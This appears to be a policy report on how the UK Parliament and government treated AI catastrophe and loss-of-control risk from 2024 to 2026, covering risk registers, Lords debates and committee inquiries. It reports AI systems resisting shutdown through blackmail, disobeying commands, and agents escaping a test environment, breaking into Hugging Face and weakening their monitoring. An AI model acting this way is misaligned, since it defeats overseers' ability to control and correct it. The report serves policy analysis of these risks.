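- **Publish a register of AI risks.** The committee thought it would be "helpful" to align this with the NSRA.

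UK Parliament's public summary, *AI large language models have started a global discussion about the future*, dismisses a "robot apocalypse" as unlikely but treats the lack of early warning indicators as a priority.

### The government's reply

The government first told the media that it did "not accept" the findings. Its formal reply, *Government response to the Committee's report 'Large language models and generative AI'* (2024), came out on 2 May and was friendlier. Stowell wrote that it showed more common ground than the first comment had suggested.

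Ministers partly met the committee's wishes on the register. Donelan said that a team in the science department, the Central AI Risk Function, was running an AI risk register that covered both catastrophic and immediate risks. The team was working with the Cabinet Office to make it consistent with the NSRA. This linked AI risks to the national assessment at a time when the published NRR had no entry for them. But ministers did not promise in their reply to publish the AI register, so outsiders could not check what "consistent" meant.

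The risk section of the government's reply described the AI Safety Institute's plans to test models for misuse, loss of control and harm to society. Those tests might eventually produce warning indicators, but the section did not address the request for them. On compulsory tests, the government agreed that voluntary measures would eventually not be enough, but it did not want to "rush to regulate" before it understood the risks.

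Stowell was disappointed that ministers had made no public commitment to stronger protection against regulatory capture. Donelan replied in a letter of 16 May that the government now had its own technical experts, and that the institute was not a regulator and would not decide the rules. This only partly met the concern, since Donelan also wrote that the team had experience from leading AI companies. Hiring such people makes the government less dependent on outside advice, but may bring the companies' assumptions into government.

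### The Lords debate

Peers debated the report on 21 November 2024, after Labour had replaced the Conservatives in government. The official record is in the House of Lords' *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). Stowell warned that "we cannot afford to let fear dominate the conversation" and said the greatest danger was failing to seize the opportunities. She also repeated the request for early warning indicators, which she thought particularly important now that AI could increasingly act by itself.

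Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, was more worried about losing control of AI than about people misusing it. He quoted the committee's phrase "non-zero likelihood" and said its assurance about the next three years was little comfort "for those of us who hope to live longer than three years". He borrowed an argument from Lord Rees, comparing precautions against a very unlikely disaster to fire insurance on a house. He also noted that only seven of the report's 259 paragraphs covered existential risk, and objected to relying on a hope that concern would decline.

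Strasburger (2024) was right about the seven paragraphs, but left out both the committee's judgement that such risks were also highly unlikely within ten years and its 13 paragraphs on catastrophic risk. The insurance comparison is reasonable up to a point, but insurers can price fire cover because they have records of thousands of fires. Nobody knows how much it would be reasonable to spend on guarding against losing control of AI, or which precautions would work.

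Lord Knight of Weymouth, who joined the committee after it had finished the report, took a position between Strasburger's and Stowell's. He agreed that an AI catastrophe was not imminent, but thought the risk needed a regulatory response, as risks in medicine and defence do.

Lord Vallance, the minister who replied, had told the earlier Lords committee as Government Chief Scientific Adviser that a two-year outlook gave the wrong answer. In his reply, Vallance (2024) called the existential threat "hotly debated" and quoted eminent AI scientists on both sides. He said the Central AI Risk Function would have to consider, in the long term, whether "autonomous harm" would emerge, when, and with what effect. Strasburger had asked specifically what the government was doing about loss of control, and Vallance's answer amounted to a promise to study it.

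Vallance also promised binding requirements for the few companies that develop the most advanced models, although he defended voluntary safety testing as the right approach. A year later, in the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025), the government could not confirm when a bill to impose those requirements would appear.

### The same question in the Commons

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was investigating AI governance at about the same time and treated catastrophic risk differently. Its interim report of August 2023 listed 12 challenges that AI governance would have to meet, including bias, privacy, copyright, jobs and the possible threat to human life. The MPs did not estimate how likely that threat was, but they wanted the government to be ready in case the people who feared it were right.

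Listing 12 challenges avoided much of the argument about crowding out, because a government could work on all of them without first deciding which fears were exaggerated. But the list gives ministers little help when they have time or money for only three. The Lords committee at least tried to rank the dangers, even if its reasons were uneven.

The committees also differed about legislation. The MPs wanted a short AI bill in the autumn of 2023, while the peers thought it was too early for extensive legislation on language models, though they wanted compulsory tests for some of them. The MPs finished their inquiry in May 2024, just before the general election, and the new government responded. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, ministers again pointed to the Central AI Risk Function and promised to give the AI Safety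 Institute a basis in law.

### How the forecasts have fared

The committee's three-year period ends in February 2027, so most of its forecasts are nearly ready to judge.

| Forecast in February 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A catastrophe with thousands of UK deaths is not likely | None has happened |
| Imminent, widespread unemployment is not plausible | It has not happened |
| Openly available models are unlikely to overtake the best closed ones | The best open models are still some months behind |
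| AI may automate some of the work of developing AI | AI writes most of the leading companies' code and does a growing share of their research |
| AI is highly likely to get better at complex tasks | AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more |

The committee's record is good, and people who expected a disaster within three years were wrong. Its measured view of AI's effect on jobs has also held up so far. Not all of its warnings about nearer harms came true either. Its reasonable worst case for disinformation was a long dispute over the validity of a national election, and no such dispute followed the general election of July 2024.

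However, the absence of a catastrophe is weaker evidence than it looks. If the chance of a catastrophe over three years had been 20%, there would still have been an 80% chance of none. The result is evidence against forecasts that a catastrophe was probable, but it barely helps to distinguish a forecast of 1% from one of 10%. The ten-year forecast about existential risk has more than seven years left.

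The forecasts have held up better than the reasons given for them. In 2023 Russell could point to AI's inability to carry out long-term plans, and the committee to its trouble with multi-step tasks. Both limitations have shrunk a great deal in under three years. In the 2026 incidents, AI agents entered computer systems without permission and weakened the monitoring they were under, though none came close to a catastrophe on the committee's scale.

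Concern about existential risk has not declined as the committee hoped. Peers returned to the subject in January 2026, and some of the people now most worried work for the companies that build the strongest models. A sceptic can answer that AI has improved enormously without killing thousands of people, and that fear is a poor measure of danger. If the government had published warning indicators when the committee asked for them, both sides could have agreed beforehand which advances should cause alarm.

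## What came of the campaign to list loss of control of AI in the National Risk Register?

The government's National Risk Register (NRR) of July 2026 has no entry for loss of control of AI. An MP had asked for one five months earlier, and the minister replied that official documents already dealt with AI as a chronic risk. The request had little organised pressure behind it. ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies Parliament about loss of control, was campaigning instead for a ban on developing superintelligence.

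### MI5's warning and ControlAI's supporters

The subject gained some official standing on 16 October 2025, when Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the Security Service (MI5), gave an annual speech on threats to the country. He said MI5 needed to examine "potential future risks from non-human, autonomous AI systems" that might evade human oversight and control. He warned about hype, said he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios and expected AI to bring real benefits, but thought it would be reckless to ignore the potential for harm. The House of Lords Library, which prepares briefings for peers, reproduced the passage.

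McCallum wanted MI5, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and others to think now about what defending the country might require in the years ahead. This supports the case for research more than the case for an emergency plan. His remarks still helped campaigners, because most earlier warnings had come from researchers and AI companies. Agencies like MI5 can also propose new risks for the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), though McCallum did not propose one here.

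By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians supported ControlAI, according to the House of Lords Library. If they all sat at Westminster, they would make up roughly 7% of the two Houses' 1,500 or so members. That is a lot for a subject few politicians discussed in 2021, although signing a statement is only a small commitment.

ControlAI also briefs members directly and helps them write speeches. It asks politicians to take a public position, whereas the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) gave ministers costed proposals for new units and officials. ControlAI's request is easier to explain to a busy MP but gives civil servants less to act on.

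### The Lords debate of January 2026

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened a 52-minute debate on 8 January 2026 by thanking ControlAI for its help with his speech. According to the official record (reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2026), he wanted the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence could cause human extinction, prevent anyone from developing it in the UK, and champion an international agreement to prohibit it. None of these aims concerns emergency planning, and nobody in the debate mentioned the National Risk Register.

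Fairfax feared that there might be only about five years left to act. Baroness Cass, a crossbencher, thought even that was optimistic. Despite McCallum's earlier caution about films, Fairfax used *Ex Machina* in the Lords to illustrate the difficulty of switching off a superintelligence.

Several speakers relied on the same evidence. Fairfax, Lord Goldsmith and Baroness Ritchie all cited a statement in which AI scientists and company bosses called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and Cass dropped some quotations because other peers had already used them. Ritchie cited the view of ControlAI's advisers that no technical solution was in sight. Goldsmith said that many of those in the room had already called for a prohibition. The debate is therefore weak evidence of what peers as a whole thought.

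Goldsmith also described an experiment in which one of Anthropic's AI systems tried to blackmail an engineer who was going to shut it down, and called it a glimpse of losing control. The House of Lords Library describes a similar recent study in which researchers gave models harmless business goals in an imaginary company and then put them under stress. Some models resorted to blackmail, leaked sensitive information and disobeyed commands.

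Such tests show that models can behave this way, but not how often they would do so in ordinary use or whether they would succeed. The Library's briefing reported that experts agreed AI systems could not yet undermine human control. It added that AISI had found that some of the capabilities needed to do so were improving.

Two peers came fairly close to asking about preparedness. Baroness Foster asked how far the government had got with its "risk analysis and action plan". Goldsmith asked whether data centres should need emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power plants do. An official writing a scenario for loss of control would have to consider that question early, because a plan that relies on turning off a machine needs someone with the authority and means to do it.

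Baroness Harding suggested a different approach, modelled on the Warnock inquiry of 1982 to 1984 into human fertilisation and embryology. Dame Mary Warnock's committee proposed a 14-day limit on research using human embryos when scientists could keep them alive for only a couple of days, and the limit has lasted for 40 years. Harding argued that AISI studies what AI models do, but that nobody has been asked to decide what they should be allowed to do. The inquiry is an encouraging precedent for making rules before a technology needs them, but unlike the embryo limit, British rules on AI would depend on American companies obeying them.

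### The doubters and the minister

Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle, a Green peer, was the most sceptical speaker. She thought there was a lot of hype about human-level AI and cited experts who doubt that language models will ever lead to it. She worried instead that public services would come to depend on AI that stops working in an emergency.

A power cut in Berlin that week had hit 45,000 households, four hospitals and 74 care homes, and many customers waited days for reconnection. The British government was funding a trial of flood prediction in six river catchments in Northumberland, and Bennett thought AI might be the solution there. An AI prediction system needs electricity and data, and a severe storm can cut off both. Planners could add this danger to the register's existing scenarios for floods and power cuts without deciding whether superintelligence is possible.

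Baroness Kidron took loss of control seriously but expected it to happen in another way. She argued that AI would escape control because people had built systems in which no one was responsible and no one could intervene in time. She was especially worried about reliance on American suppliers, and cited a £240 million contract that the Ministry of Defence had just awarded to the software company Palantir.

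Lord Leong, replying for the government, accepted that some experts thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was possible by 2030 and said ministers were preparing for rapid progress. He added that AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models and would distribute up to £15 million for research on keeping AI controllable.

Leong did not directly answer any of Fairfax's three demands. Much of his speech was about skills, regulation and investment, including about £500 million to support British AI companies. He defended regulating most AI at the point of use. When Lord Clement-Jones asked whether this gave the developers of general-purpose systems a free pass, Leong said the government was still working out at which level to regulate. He described research that might prevent a loss of control but did not give a plan for dealing with one.

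### The question about the register

Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP for Dewsbury and Batley, asked on 20 February 2026 whether the next edition of the NRR would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, answered five days later without saying yes or no. He gave the usual statement about keeping risks under review, then wrote that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the *Chronic Risks Analysis* also covered it.

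Jarvis also disclosed in his reply that the science department's own AI risk register included loss-of-control scenarios. Two years earlier, ministers had said only that this register covered catastrophic and immediate risks. Mohamed did not get a commitment, but he learned that someone in government had considered loss of control in enough detail to describe it.

The science department received two questions on the same day. The first was whether it considered current risk modelling for the most advanced AI adequate. Narayan, the minister for AI, described AISI's purpose and its work to make evaluations more rigorous, but did not say whether the modelling was adequate. The second was about the risks of advanced AI across government. Narayan described a "long-term, science-led approach" that allowed for the possibility of very rapid progress. Leong had told peers almost exactly the same thing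 in January.

According to the House of Lords Library, Narayan wrote in December 2025 that many experts took loss of control seriously and that it deserved close attention. By the spring of 2026, ministers were no longer dismissing the idea, but they had not explained why a risk that deserved close attention, and for which officials already had scenarios, should stay out of the main national assessment.

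### Does "chronic" answer the question?

A chronic risk can still cause acute emergencies. The UK government classes climate change as chronic, for example, but the 2026 register has separate entries for heatwaves and three kinds of flooding. Classing AI as chronic therefore does not settle whether some of its effects need their own entries.

Parallel Parliament's *Climate Change* (2025) records a similar exchange from the previous October. An MP asked how officials had considered climate tipping points, the thresholds beyond which a change becomes very hard to reverse. Jarvis replied that the register was for distinct emergencies likely to occur within two to five years, and that officials considered longer-term trends when they reviewed those entries. This answer makes more sense for a tipping point, which may take decades to unfold, than for an AI system that escapes control within hours.

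Loss of control can take either form, however. The House of Lords Library, drawing on an international scientific report, distinguishes passive from active loss of control. It is passive when people stop supervising AI properly, perhaps because its decisions are too fast or complex to follow, or because they fear falling behind competitors who are automating. It is active when an AI system undermines the people trying to control it, for instance by hiding what it can do.

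Kidron was describing something close to passive loss of control, which develops gradually and would be hard to date, so it can reasonably be called a chronic risk. Active loss of control could be a distinct event that needs an emergency response, which is how the government defines an acute risk. In replying, Jarvis gave both the same label.

The label has practical consequences:

| | Acute risk in the NSRA | AI as a chronic risk |
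|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A reasonable worst-case scenario | None for loss of control in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* |
| Scores | Likelihood and impact, with expert review | None |
| Planning | A lead department must make sure that plans for response and recovery exist | No matching commitment |
| Worst cases | A Cabinet Office operational plan if the impact is catastrophic | No matching commitment |
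| Other risks | Planners can trace how one emergency sets off another | Owners of acute risks must show how AI affects them |

The planning row matters most, because a scenario in one department's register does not oblige other organisations to prepare for it. The Cabinet Office says the system relies on lead departments to provide a clear line of accountability. The science department would be the natural lead for loss of control, and may already have plans to go with its scenarios. But an emergency of this kind could also involve the police, the intelligence agencies, electricity companies and data centre operators, some of which may not know the scenario exists.

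The government commissioned the research organisation RAND to study how to respond to a loss of control of AI, and RAND published its report in July 2025, the same month as the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. According to the House of Lords Library's summary, the report recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. It also recommends that developers have procedures for raising the alarm and for containing a system quickly, and that governments consider compulsory reporting and protect whistleblowers.

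These are emergency measures. It is hard to see why officials would want criteria for detecting an incident if they thought the risk could only build up gradually. They may have classed AI as chronic because most of its effects are gradual, and then never reviewed the exceptions.

### Is it too unlikely or too far away?

If the register included only emergencies "likely to occur" within two to five years, as Jarvis put it, it would leave out loss of control, but also many of the risks it already lists. In the matrix the UK government published with the 2026 edition, at least a dozen risks have a likelihood below 0.2%. The formal threshold for inclusion was far lower, at about 1 in 100,000 a year.

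Suppose officials think there is a 1% chance that AI capable of evading control will exist within five years, and a 1% chance that it would then cause a national emergency in that time. The combined chance is 1 in 10,000 over five years, or about 1 in 50,000 a year on average. That is twice the threshold, even though both assumptions are much more sceptical than the views of the experts Leong mentioned. The figures are illustrative, and someone who considers the idea impossible will use smaller ones. But an official who accepts that AGI could arrive by 2030 can no longer say that the danger is more than five years away.

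That is a change from 2021, when the forecast in *Future Proof* put human-level AI at around 2040. The campaigners spent years asking for a longer horizon so that the NSRA could include AI. Expected dates are now close enough that the existing horizon would be long enough, at least for accidents. A deliberate loss of control would probably count as a malicious risk, which officials assess over only two years.

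The overlap with existing entries is a better defence for officials. If an AI system disabled a payment network or a power grid, responders could use the plans for a cyberattack or a blackout.

This works for the damage but not the cause. After the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, which began with a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, engineers could identify and remove the fault, which did not react to what they did. An AI system that was actively evading control might copy itself elsewhere or interfere with the repair, and responders would have to contain it before it was safe to reconnect anything. They would also need to know whom to call at the company that built it. Existing plans for attacks by human hackers deal with some of this, so the gap is smaller than campaigners sometimes imply, though officials would have to write the scenario to know its size.

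### What went into the 2026 register

The UK government published the new edition on 14 July 2026. Its accompanying guide describes seven new risks:

- a cyberattack on water infrastructure
- a cyberattack on data infrastructure
- disruption to data infrastructure from other causes
- "digital resilience failure", based on the 2024 IT outage
- interference in British democracy
- serious disruption to the criminal justice system
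- accidental damage to the network that carries gas around the country

The Cabinet Office's announcement, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), also counts seven additions but includes a cyberattack on police systems, which the guide leaves out. The police attack and the disruption to criminal justice may be the same entry described differently. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* also lists an attack on police systems among the additions.

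Loss of control is still not on either list, and the 2025 edition had no entry for it. The public documents do not show whether the classified NSRA treats it differently.

The UK government's guide mentions AI in three ways. It lists AI as an example of a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antibiotic resistance. It also describes AI as making other risks worse, because AI can automate cyberattacks and let less skilled people carry them out. Finally, a section on "technology and AI" introduces the new entries on data infrastructure and digital failure, but those entries are about dependence on vulnerable computer systems in general, and AI is only part of the background.

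Ministers presented the edition in much the same way. According to the Cabinet Office, Darren Jones, the minister responsible, said AI offered great opportunities but also gave criminals new ways to carry out cyberattacks. The department's progress report on resilience, published the same day, put AI under longer-term challenges and mentioned jobs, social trust and fake videos. Both dealt with what people do with AI or how society adapts to it, and neither mentioned an AI system acting against its operators.

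The most useful change for AI is that whenever officials revise the register, the owner of each acute risk must show how chronic risks, including AI, appear in that risk and make it worse. The department responsible for cyberattacks therefore has to consider how AI helps attackers, and the health department should consider whether AI makes a deliberate release of disease easier. This partly addresses CLTR's 2023 complaint that AI could worsen accidents, cyberattacks and disinformation.

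But the rule applies only to risks that already have an owner. It makes nobody responsible for identifying emergencies that AI could cause but no existing entry describes. Loss of control could still be left without an owner, even if every department correctly records how AI affects its own risks.

The register also contains good precedents for planning around something that has not happened. The pandemic entry covers "disease X", an illness from a pathogen that nobody has yet identified. Officials give it a 5–25% chance over five years and assume that up to half the population could develop symptoms. They can defend that estimate by counting earlier pandemics, which they cannot do for AI. The entry for a nuclear miscalculation between other countries is a closer comparison, because there have been only near misses. The guide's matrix still gives it a likelihood of 1–5%, so officials are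 evidently willing to use judgement when they have no past cases to count.

Leaving a risk out of the register may also affect people outside government. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters*, published by the BCI, the professional body for business continuity managers, warns that organisations may fail to prepare for threats in the register because their own priorities differ from it. It recommends that they compare their assessments with a wide range of sources. A company that uses the register as its main checklist will find no scenario in which it loses control of its own AI systems, though it will find several new cyberattack scenarios, some of which could theoretically cause mass casualties, as Infosecurity Magazine reported.

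### The letter about foreign technology

Another group of MPs tried to influence the same edition. On 22 April 2026 Berry (2026), the Green MP for Brighton Pavilion, and several colleagues wrote to Jones, warning that a foreign government might interfere with digital systems the UK relies on. They wanted the register to cover the risks of depending on foreign technology. They also sent the letter to the chairs of two select committees, Chi Onwurah of Science, Innovation and Technology and Matt Western of the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, who could keep asking about it if ministers did not act.

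Jones could have given these MPs the same answer Mohamed got. The UK Government had included a chapter on the dominance of global technology companies in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, alongside one on AI. Yet the July edition contained new entries on data infrastructure and digital failure, which cover some of the MPs' concerns.

The match is incomplete. A foreign government could order a company to cut off British customers, and the company would do so using its legitimate access, which makes this neither an accident like the CrowdStrike outage nor an outside cyberattack. There is also no sign that the letter caused the additions, which officials had probably started drafting before April.

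The UK government attributed the entry on digital failure to lessons from the 2024 outage, and the entry on water to reported attacks on the sector. MPs worried about technological dependence could therefore point to a disruption that millions of people remembered, while in July 2026 those worried about loss of control still had to rely mainly on experiments, forecasts and a carefully worded paragraph from the head of MI5.

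## What did parliamentary committees ask for after the AI incidents of 2026?

By September 2026, people worried about loss of control over AI could cite real incidents. Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute (AISI) had reported cases in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, took serious actions their operators had not intended. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

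Committees of MPs and peers mostly responded to these cases by asking for legal powers over AI companies, rather than for a new entry in the National Risk Register (NRR), which the government had updated in July.

### The first questions

Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan, the AI minister, on 4 September. In the letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked how the government had assessed what the Hugging Face incident meant for the UK's AI safety framework. She also asked which reporting rules applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate, how far ministers trusted the companies' own tests, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She did not mention the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) or the NRR.

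Onwurah also raised a conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, intended to keep chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research, while working for Anthropic. Many of the few people who understand the most advanced models have worked for the companies that build them, so any official assessment of AI is likely to face the same problem.

Narayan made a written statement to the Commons three days later. Narayan (2026) explained in *Artificial intelligence update* that in each of the summer's cases, people had set an agent a task and left it to work for hours or days, and the agent alone decided how to do it. He accepted that the ability to control such systems had to advance along with what they could do.

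The statement also reported AISI's finding that the length of the cyber tasks advanced models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most of the newest models were well ahead of that trend. At that rate, the length would increase about fivefold in a year and 28-fold over two years, the period for which officials assess malicious risks. The danger may not rise in proportion to task length, but a cyberattack scenario written at the start of that period could be badly out of date by the end. This supports the Lords committee's advice in 2021 to reassess fast-changing risks more often.

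The government also announced an "agentic AI incident response capability", according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). The magazine Computer Weekly compared it to a team of first responders for cyberattacks. The government was therefore preparing to respond to AI emergencies while its own risk register still treated AI as a chronic risk.

Ministers had no law on the most advanced AI models, although Labour had promised in its 2024 manifesto to set binding rules for the companies that make them. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but by mid-October they had not used that power, according to Rough.

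### The human rights committee

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of six MPs and six peers, published the first of the autumn's committee reports on 14 September, having started work on it in July 2025. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for an AI bill and a new regulator. The committee wanted the law to ban the most dangerous uses of AI and regulate others according to risk.

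Their examples included sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, prisoner-profiling software that disproportionately affects ethnic minorities, and face recognition in public places without consent. These harms affect many people but do not produce a single emergency, so they would fit badly in the NSRA. In 2024 a Lords committee had feared that talk of catastrophe would distract from more immediate harms like these, but here a committee devoted a whole report to them.

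The committee's main complaint was that large developers can pass legal liability on to the businesses and public bodies that use their systems, though these users are often less able to spot a fault. It made 20 recommendations, including a duty of due diligence for developers as well as users and a ban on software that infers people's emotions (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law*). The government had until mid-November to reply.

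The committee had finished taking evidence before many of the year's best-known incidents, so its report is not really a response to them. It does record that on 20 July Narayan became a minister in both the Cabinet Office, which compiles the NSRA, and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. This matters for risk assessment because an MP who wanted an entry on loss of control could now press a single minister about it.

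### The business committee's hearing

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, under the Labour MP Liam Byrne, took up the incidents more directly and invited four AI companies to give evidence. Its *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists questions the committee might ask, including whether the companies would accept compulsory reporting of serious incidents. These would include deception, unauthorised copying and signs "that human control may be failing", a phrase close to a definition of loss of control.

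Byrne had also written to Narayan about regulation. Narayan (2026) replied on 23 September that the safety and security of the British people was the government's overriding priority. He said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" but did not say which ones he preferred.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee held its hearing on 13 October. *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists three panels. The first was researchers, some of whom had left AI companies, the second was the four companies, and the third was AISI's director and two senior officials, one of whom was Cat Little, the most senior civil servant in the Cabinet Office.

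A former OpenAI researcher told the MPs that an Anthropic employee had estimated a 5% chance of AI plotting against humanity (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). Officials could do little with that figure because it is second-hand, has no time period, and covers plots that might fail. But it suggests that some people inside the companies think the danger is well above the normal threshold for considering a risk in the NSRA.

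In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne described "disarray among the tech giants" over safety rules. He also said senior officials had admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act.

The committee turned the hearing into a long-term inquiry, promising to track its recommendations and return to unanswered questions. That gives it an advantage over the temporary Lords committee of 2020–21, which could not press ministers for better answers.

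### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the inquiry's first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. It lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety, and the first is that nobody has defined which harms are acceptable or set thresholds for risk. The committee wanted government to make those decisions, with advice from researchers and industry, and to answer to Parliament for them.

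The NSRA would not fill this gap, because its entry threshold only determines whether a risk is likely enough to consider. A country can list a risk and still tolerate it, as Britain does with floods. Deciding that a company must not release a model is a different kind of judgement, and someone must be willing to enforce it.

The NSRA's units could still be a starting point. For example, ministers could rule that no model should have more than a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing over 1,000 people, which combines the NSRA's entry threshold with its top band for deaths. This rule would at least specify an event, a probability and a period, unlike the 5% that MPs heard about in October.

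Checking such a limit would be very hard. If testers run a model 1,000 times and see no serious failure, they can be 95% confident only that it fails in fewer than about three runs in 1,000. To show that it fails in fewer than 1 in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 runs without a serious failure, and the tests would have to resemble the way people use the model. A yearly limit would be even harder to check, since millions of people may use the same model many times.

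A threshold based on a model's abilities would be more practical, because nobody would have to estimate the chance of a disaster. For instance, the law could require extra safeguards once a model can carry out a certain kind of attack in a test. Ministers would still have to choose which abilities count, and they would probably have to revise the list often.

### What the assessors would need

Several of the committee's other gaps concern information. AISI tests models because companies let it, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release or disclosure of incidents. Nor does it ensure that anyone acts when AISI thinks a model is riskier than its developer does. The committee therefore identified a need for:

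- **Legal access to models**, so that a company could not keep testers out of the system it was most worried about.
- **Compulsory incident reports**, which would give officials a record of failures to learn from.
- **Independent checks on safety claims**, along with evidence of safety before a release.
- **Controls on use inside the companies**, where a model may be doing real work long before the public sees it.
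- **A power to stop** a company from making a model available.

Incident reports would probably help risk assessors most, since a lack of evidence can keep a risk out of the NSRA. A few years of reports would show how often agents get past safeguards, how long people take to notice and whether containment works. Officials could use all of that in a loss-of-control scenario. The reports would not show how likely a catastrophe is, because none of the incidents would be catastrophes.

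MPs currently depend on what companies choose to publish. A company that reports openly can look more dangerous than one that says nothing, so any count of voluntary reports partly reflects how honest companies are. A legal duty to report incidents would reduce this problem, but MPs would have to define an incident carefully enough that companies could not classify embarrassing ones as something else.

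Independent checking is harder to arrange. AISI has expertise that few other public bodies can match, but it is part of government and was one of the organisations that reported an incident over the summer, so another body may need to examine its mistakes. The regulator proposed by the human rights committee might be able to do that, though the committee designed it to protect people's rights rather than to test frontier models.

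Neither the summaries of the two committees' reports nor the list of ten gaps mentions the NSRA or the NRR. The omission is understandable, because an entry in the register does not give anyone access to a model or require a company to report. It also means that the MPs who wanted definitions of harm and the officials who already score harm for 87 other risks were working separately on related problems.

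### The case against new rules

In a debate on 4 June, before the Hugging Face incident, a peer summed up ministers' hesitation. According to the record on Parallel Parliament, the peer said Britain "fears impeding growth" and points to Europe, where regulation has damaged innovation. The peer did not accept that regulation and growth were opposites, and noted that the government was willing to legislate on cybersecurity.

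The government's own argument was more about flexibility. According to the House of Lords transcript, it told the human rights inquiry that "static forms of regulation" might not suit the direction AI was taking, and it preferred schemes that could adapt over time. This is a good reason not to write technical limits into an Act of Parliament, but a weaker objection to compulsory incident reports, since a duty to report failures does not go out of date when models improve.

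Both committees tried to answer the worry that safety rules would slow growth. The human rights committee said its proposals need not prevent AI from helping the economy where this could be done safely. The business committee argued that safety rules would help growth because people will not adopt AI they do not trust. It cited estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to Britain's annual productivity growth, worth up to £38 billion in extra annual output.

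Those figures show how much is at stake, but not whether rules would help or hurt. The bottom of the range is only about £12 billion. If new rules delayed all of AI's benefits by three months, annual output would be roughly £3 billion to £10 billion lower than otherwise while the gains were building up. That would be a serious cost, but the real loss would probably be much smaller, because compulsory tests would mostly delay new frontier models and businesses could keep using existing ones.

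A harder objection is that Britain may not be able to enforce the rules. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged that most leading developers are based in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but it would struggle to control how a Californian company uses a model internally, or to recall an openly available Chinese model that people have already downloaded.

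### The prime minister's answer

Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, gave the fullest response so far on 30 November, at the Commons Liaison Committee, where select committee chairs question the prime minister. He read from a letter AISI had sent him the day before. In it, AISI warned that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it said it was highly uncertain about this, according to the transcript published by Byrne (2026) in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

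Burnham was particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. He proposed four principles for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue when it took over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Under these principles, people should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should serve the public good.

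Much of this matches what the committees wanted, but the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) contains few new legal obligations for AI developers:

| Request | Government's position on 30 November |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | None yet; AISI will publish proposed international standards for discussion |
| Legal access to models | Ministers ask companies to be transparent and offer them AISI's help with evaluation |
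| Compulsory incident reports | A principle for the international agreement, with no domestic duty on AI developers announced |
| Independent checks | Also a principle; Burnham suggested that experts might work inside the companies |
| Power to halt a release | Not mentioned |
| AI bill and new regulator | Not mentioned |

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services such as energy and health to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and would extend the rules to data centres and managed IT providers. But a developer whose agent escaped from a test and harmed nobody in Britain would probably not have to report the escape under the bill.

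Burnham also announced an AI Cabinet committee, which he will chair, and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. The review followed an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he thought AI tools had probably made possible. He told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defence and protecting public services, so funding was less of a problem than the law.

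Byrne said the principles echoed much of his committee's report. The report was less than a fortnight old, so some influence is plausible. But Burnham attributed his intervention to AISI, other leaders and conversations with the companies, where some people had told him that governments needed to step in. Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence, and asked whether the companies would follow the principles. Burnham answered by talking about those conversations and did not point to any way of making the companies comply.

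International agreement would solve part of the enforcement problem, but Britain cannot secure it alone. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports using the G20 presidency to seek global guardrails against loss of control, and warns that they need American and Chinese backing. Some MPs want domestic action sooner. On 4 December the chair of the technology committee called for urgent regulation after warnings that AI could threaten internet encryption (Politics Home, *Urgent Regulation Needed Over AI Threat To Encryption, Says Tech Committee Chair*, 2026).

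## What happens when outsiders do the assessment, or a legislature orders one?

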